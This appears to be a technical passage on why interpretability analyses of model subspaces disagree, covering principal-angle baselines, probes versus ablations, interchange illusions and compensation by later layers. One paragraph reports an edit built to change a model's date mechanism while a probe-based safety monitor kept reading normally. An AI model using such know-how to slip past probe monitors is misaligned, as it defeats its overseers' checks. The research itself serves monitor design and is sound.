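Two careful analyses can reach different conclusions about the same subspace without either containing a mistake. One may call it a reasoning subspace and the other a validation subspace, or one may find that removing it has no effect while the other finds that removing it makes the model fail the task. The first things to check are, in order, whether the analyses found the same subspace, whether the model uses the information in it, and whether the intervention created the effect. If those checks don't explain the disagreement, later layers may be compensating for the intervention, the prompts may differ, the similarity measure may be misleading, or a label may go beyond the evidence.

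### Principal angles and the random baseline

Two subspaces of rank $k$ have $k$ principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only over directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier angles. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$.

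For example, if the columns of $U$ are the first two axes in three dimensions and the columns of $V$ are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, then $U^\top V$ has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0° and 53°. The two planes share one direction exactly, but the average angle of 27° doesn't show this.

The angles need to be compared with those between random subspaces. For random subspaces of ranks $k$ and $m$ in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines add up to $km/d$ on average. If $k$ is the smaller rank, there are $k$ angles, so their squared cosines average $m/d$.

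| Random subspaces | Average squared cosine | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|
| A direction and a rank-2 subspace, 4,096 dimensions | 0.0005 | 88.7° |
| Two rank-4 subspaces, 2,304 dimensions | 0.0017 | 87.6° |
| A direction and a rank-1,180 subspace, 8,192 dimensions | 0.14 | 68° |

An angle of 88° between a "reasoning" direction and a rank-2 "validation" subspace in Qwen3-8B is therefore what chance would produce, so it is not evidence of specialisation. The last row matters for large subspaces such as the conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1-70B, which would contain about 14% of the squared length of a random direction.

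Even exactly perpendicular subspaces needn't have separate functions. Huang and Hahn trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network learned to represent the groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each. Its only task was to reproduce its input, and the separation came from which features occurred together.

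An angle well below the baseline can also be misleading, because activations don't use all dimensions equally. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) averaged Gemma 2 2B's activations for each day of the year. The 365 averages effectively occupied about 12 of the model's 2,304 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. Two random directions within 12 dimensions are typically about 73° apart, so an angle of 73° might show only that both analyses found directions with high variance. Drawing the random subspaces from the directions that the activations occupy gives a fairer baseline.

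It also helps to know how much a method's results vary between runs. Fadnavis and colleagues trained a subspace for date reasoning from five random starting points. At rank 4, the resulting subspaces were 12–34° apart, so a 30° difference between two research groups' subspaces could come from the training alone. At rank 6, the largest principal angle averaged 87.7°. The researchers conclude both that the rank-6 subspaces are scattered like random ones and that they share a four-dimensional core. These conclusions contradict each other, and the largest angle would be close to 90° under either one, so readers need all six angles to tell between them.

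Subspaces from different layers are harder to compare, since later layers can move information into new directions. In Gemma 2 2B, linear probes predicted the day of the year almost perfectly at each of the first four layers ($R^2$ of at least 0.991), but the median squared cosine between the layer-1 probe and those at other layers was only 0.003. A wide angle between a subspace at layer 22 and one at layer 24 therefore doesn't show that they carry different information. A better test is to swap the contents of the earlier subspace between inputs and measure how much the contents of the later one change.

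### A date that a probe can read but the model may not use

Once we know which subspaces the analyses found, the next step is to check whether the model uses them. Fadnavis and colleagues studied a case in which reading from a subspace and removing it gave opposite results. They asked models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, answered 42% of them correctly.

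They trained a probe at layer 1 to predict the sine and cosine of the date's position in the year, so that 31 December sits next to 1 January. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.981. They then trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer and compared the effects of removing each.

| What they removed at layer 1 | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the activation's length removed |
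|---|---|---|
| Probe's directions | 0.6 | 3% |
| Random rank-4 subspace | 0.04 | 4% |
| 50 date-related sparse-autoencoder features | 11.5 | 58% |
| Top four principal components | 18.5 | Not reported |
| Trained rank-4 subspace | 42.0 | 19% |

The trained subspace lay at an average of 87.9° from the probe's directions, about the angle expected by chance. Removing a trained subspace also cut accuracy from 44% to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect. In a test of single-digit addition with only 25 prompts, removing the directions of a perfectly accurate probe again did little harm, while removing a trained subspace lowered accuracy by 68 points.

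There is a good mathematical reason to expect such a split. Let $x$ be the activation with its mean subtracted, $z$ the property that the probe predicts, and $f(x)$ the model's output. The best linear probe points along

$$u_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xz],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the single direction whose removal changes the output most is, to a first approximation, the one that maximises

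$$u^\top G\,u, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big].$$

The two directions can differ because the first formula depends only on the activations and the labels, while the second depends on how the remaining layers respond.

The probe's success is weak evidence of what a model has learned to do with dates, because the same kind of probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.956 in an untrained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Fadnavis and colleagues also built an edit that shifted their measure of the model's date mechanism by 71 days while the probe's reading stayed within 5.7 days of the right date. They argue that a probe used as a safety monitor could miss such a change, although they designed the edit with full knowledge of both subspaces.

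It is less clear that the trained subspace is where the model works out durations. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but standard DAS learns from swaps that should produce a specific new answer, whereas they trained four directions so that removing them would do as much damage as possible. (One description in the paper has the training minimise the damage, but the results make sense only if it maximised it.) Removing these directions was therefore bound to have a large effect. Kean and Boix-Adsera's ablation result doesn't have this weakness.

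The damage was fairly selective. Removing the trained subspace left accuracy at 100% on simple addition and counting, but lowered it from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about how many items remain. Removing the 50 sparse-autoencoder features took away three times as much of the activation and did less harm, so the size of the edit does not explain the damage.

After the trained subspace at layer 1 was ablated, none of the model's answers to the date questions began with a whole number. The features most aligned with this subspace respond to forms of "to be", which appear in the phrase leading up to the answer. The subspace may therefore represent the fact that a number of days should come next, not the dates or the duration. Another method, which estimates the importance of attention heads from gradients, found the strongest effects at layer 24. The ablation at layer 1 could have blocked that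 later computation by removing something it needs.

The probe's null result may also have another explanation. The implementation notes appear to describe editing only the position just before the answer. If so, later attention steps could still fetch both dates from the tokens that state them.

The study also leaves the question open for late layers. Fadnavis and colleagues report that the probe and the trained subspace are nearly perpendicular at all 26 layers, but they compared each layer's probe with the subspace trained at layer 1. The probes point in different directions at different layers, so a probe at layer 20 would probably be far from the layer-1 subspace whether or not the model used the probe's direction.

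A direct test would swap the activations along the probe's directions between two prompts, at every token. If the model uses those directions, replacing March 15 with March 5 along them should change the answer from 99 to 109. The same test is worth running on any late-layer signal that is easy to read, such as the words for "correct" that appear late in the CountDown model.

### An effect created by the swap

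Interchange can itself mislead, because swapping a subspace can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally send the information through that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and call it an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the output depends only on the second. The base activation is $h = (-1, 0)$ and the source is $s = (1, 0)$. The second entry is 0 in both, so the output is the same for both prompts. Now swap the contents of the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

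$$h + vv^\top(s-h) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The output changes from 0 to 1, although the second entry is the same in both prompts. The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but doesn't differ. Swapping either direction alone leaves the output unchanged, but swapping the diagonal changes the activation along the dormant direction because the prompts differ along the disconnected one.

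In another example from Makelov and colleagues, a hidden layer turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals $x$. An equal mix of the first two numbers passes the same tests as the third, which is the obvious carrier of the signal. The table gives the output for an input of 1. The swap uses values from an input of 5, and the other two edits use zero as the reference.

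| Edit | Third number | Equal mix of the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 5 | 5 |
| Retention | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |

Makelov and colleagues point out that the two directions match under interchange, and the same arithmetic gives the results in the other two rows. The directions are perpendicular, so two research groups could each find a different one, pass all three tests and disagree about where the signal is. Passing both the retention and ablation tests, as Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace did, doesn't rule this out.

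Makelov and colleagues then looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John visit a store and John gives something to somebody. The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal inside the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then swapped the activations along each direction between prompts in which the two names traded places.

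| What they swapped | Share of the right name's lead removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

If a swap removes more than 100% of the correct name's lead, the wrong name leads on average. Swapping one direction in the MLP removed nearly half the lead, although swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Most of the single-direction effect also disappeared after removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activation space have no effect on its output.

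The residual-stream direction held up much better, still removing 127.5% of the lead after the corresponding correction. A direction calculated from what the later attention heads respond to, without any training on the model's output, flipped 45.1% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues consider subspaces of the residual stream less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for most work on late layers. Nearly all residual-stream directions have some effect on later layers, but some have only a weak effect, and a training procedure that rewards changes in the output could still exploit them.

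### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. On their view, if removing that part weakens the effect, the loss results from this geometry and isn't evidence of an error.

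Their main example uses the three-number network. The direction for the third number, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5. Using only the remainder gives 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct would fail the test.

This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. A projection requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore closes the gap, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to widen the gap. But the test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the supposedly illusory mix of the first two numbers also gives 5 after the same correction.

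Both sides accept that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary in such a small example, since rotating the hidden layer puts the mix in the place of the third number. Wu and colleagues compare the network to computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a real model can't be rotated so freely, because the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. They also think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that happen to cancel. The choice between these views depends partly on whether the boundaries between components are meaningful. In a trained transformer they are, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to its own coordinates.

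Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. They think that a direction that flips 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, looks like a failure to find anything. The share of the lead removed can be large even if behaviour doesn't change. For example, if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, it would lose about 50% of its lead, but the model would still favour it. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer.

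The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is convincing, but the 4.2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS separately on each attention head in layer 8, every head scored 0%, even though two of them are known to carry the signal. Those two together scored under 20%. A component can evidently contribute to an answer without being able to flip it alone, which is also why Makelov and colleagues prefer measuring changes in the lead to counting flipped answers. Two analyses may therefore disagree about whether a component matters only because they use different measures.

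The conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), kept the title and added Atticus Geiger as an author. Geiger had helped to introduce DAS and to write the reply. By then the two sides agreed on much. Makelov and colleagues had never claimed that swapping subspaces is useless, and Wu and colleagues agreed that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on new ones.

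Whichever word they prefer, researchers can compare the edited activations with those that ordinary prompts produce. In the two-entry example, no prompt produces $(0, 1)$. They can also look for the same subspace without training on the output, for example by subtracting average activations, and see whether it has the same effect.

### Compensation by later layers

Ablating the subspace may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that some later components in language models are normally inactive but take over when an earlier component is removed.

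Suppose the right token leads its rival by 5 logits, of which the subspace contributes 3. Ablating the subspace would cut the lead to 2 if nothing else changed. If a later attention head that normally contributes nothing responds by adding 2, the lead falls only to 4. An analysis that measures the change in the final output then finds an effect of 1, while one that measures the subspace's direct contribution finds an effect of 3.

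Researchers can tell which is happening by ablating the subspace while holding the later components' outputs at their values from the intact run. In the example, the lead then falls to 2. Holding every later component fixed would also block effects that normally pass through those components, so fixing one layer at a time is a better way to find the layer that compensates.

Ablating a subspace can have a small effect because a backup component compensates or because the model holds a second copy of the information. The second copy is already present in the intact run, whereas a backup component changes its output only after the ablation. Comparing each later component's output in the intact and ablated runs distinguishes the two cases. Models can also undo an edit directly, as most of the models in Guda's experiments did after a single scrambling.

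### Subspaces that change with the text

Two groups may also get different subspaces because they used different prompts. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) tests how much the subspaces for different texts overlap. For each text, tailcalled collected the activations at every layer and token, found their leading directions by SVD, and let each layer add to the residual stream only along the first $n$ of these directions. They then looked for the smallest $n$ that made the text at least as probable as in the intact model.

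A short passage about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. Across four texts, the overlap between any two subspaces matched the random expectation, $n_1n_2/4096$, to within about 1%. By that formula, two texts that need 2,000 dimensions each would share the equivalent of about 977. In a larger run of 1,291 generated texts, at least half the texts used any given dimension.

The experiment can't establish that no part of the residual stream specialises in a topic, though the result might suggest it. tailcalled describes it as something of a null result and notes that it pooled all the layers, which could hide a subspace that matters at only one depth. The counts also depend on the length of the text. The passage has roughly 70 tokens, which over 32 layers give about 2,300 vectors, and these can span at most about 2,300 dimensions. Finding a subspace that includes nearly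 all of these dimensions does little to identify the few directions that matter for a task.

Fadnavis and colleagues' results show more directly how prompts matter. When they trained the date subspace separately on two halves of the same set of questions, the two subspaces were less than 15° apart on average. When they applied one subspace to questions with a different wording, accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 36 on the original wording. The drop was smaller partly because the model got only 17.5% of the reworded questions right to begin with. But the model also kept about half its accuracy on those questions, so the subspace was partly specific to the original wording.

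If two analyses used different prompts, each group should test its subspace on the other group's prompts. If both subspaces work on both sets, the angle between them may not matter much. If each works only on its own prompts, neither should be given a general label such as "reasoning".

### Similar activations with different outputs

One group may conclude that a model treats two prompts alike because their activations are similar, while another finds that the model responds to them differently. For example, the activations $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the model gives opposite answers if its output depends on the sign of the second entry.

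*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares activations in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B at words with two meanings, such as "bank" in sentences about money and about a river. The activations differed most in the middle layers and became more similar again in the late ones, but the next-token predictions, measured with the logit lens, differed most in the final layers.

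The contrast is a good reason not to use late-layer cosine similarity to measure whether a model distinguishes two things. Some of the increase in predictive difference may come from the logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers. (The dispute over the J-lens is also partly about what each lens measures.) Scott and colleagues also chose only pairs for which the model's predictions differed by a set amount.

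They then swapped the activation at the ambiguous word between the two sentences and report that the late-layer differences still determined the output. This result is partly guaranteed, because replacing the whole vector after the last layer must transfer the prediction made at that position, however similar the two vectors are. Swapping only a few directions would show which part of the small difference matters.

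### Labels that the evidence doesn't settle

Sometimes both groups have the same subspace and agree on every experimental result, but still use different names. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability. Each experiment rules out some explanations, and those that remain form an equivalence class, which means they cannot be told apart by any result so far. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

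Prompts can have the same limitation. If sentiment and topic always change together across a set of prompts, no analysis of those prompts can show which one a direction represents. Similarly, we can't use Kean and Boix-Adsera's syllogisms to tell "reasoning", "validation" and "verdict" apart, because every item includes a conclusion to judge.

A subspace also doesn't determine which axes researchers should use to describe it. Suppose a plane carries two facts about an argument: whether it is valid (1 or −1 on the first axis) and whether its conclusion is plausible (1 or −1 on the second). Another group could use the plane's diagonals as axes instead. Arguments for which the two values match lie along one diagonal, which the group might call "endorsement". Arguments for which they differ lie along the other, which it might call "conflict between logic and belief". Removing or swapping the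 whole plane has the same effect under either description.

Swapping one axis between two activations can help show which description is better. For example, the base could be a valid argument with a plausible conclusion, $(1, 1)$, and the source an invalid one with a plausible conclusion, $(-1, 1)$. Swapping the validity axis gives $(-1, 1)$, which ordinary prompts produce, and should change the model's judgement of validity. Swapping the endorsement diagonal gives $(0, 0)$, which no prompt in the example produces. If the model's later layers respond sensibly to the first edit and erratically to the second, the validity axis is the better description, at least for these prompts.

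Joshi and colleagues recommend stating an analysis's estimand, the exact quantity it measures. Doing so may be enough to resolve a disagreement. A probe measures how well a property can be read, an MVS search finds a small subspace that preserves the answer, and Fadnavis and colleagues' training finds the subspace whose removal does the most damage. All three could be correct about the same layer and return different directions. A statement such as "the model got this item wrong because its validation subspace failed" implies something about what would have happened on one particular prompt under an edit that nobody made, which none of the three methods measures.

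### Patterns of disagreement and how to resolve them

| Pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Two subspaces for the same job are nearly perpendicular | Different layers, training runs or methods, or two unrelated subspaces | Compare the angles with random and repeated-run baselines, then interchange one subspace and see whether the other's contents change |
| A probe reads a property, but removing its directions does nothing | The model doesn't use those directions, or it gets the information from other tokens or a second copy | Interchange the directions at every token and predict the new answer |
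| Swapping a small subspace changes the output, but swapping the whole activation doesn't | The swap activates a dormant direction | Remove the disconnected part and compare the edited activations with natural ones |
| Keeping a subspace preserves the task, but removing it has little effect | A second copy, or compensation by later layers | Ablate the subspace while holding later outputs fixed, one layer at a time |
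| One group finds that a component matters and another finds that it doesn't | One counts flipped answers and the other measures changes in the lead | Report both measures, and test components together as well as alone |
| Each subspace works only on its own group's prompts | The subspaces depend on wording or content | Test both subspaces on both sets of prompts and on a third, new set |
| Two activations look alike but lead to different outputs | A small difference lies along a direction to which later layers respond strongly | Interchange only that direction |
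| The groups agree on the subspace and its effects but not on its name | The tasks don't separate the proposed jobs | Add prompts on which the names predict different results |
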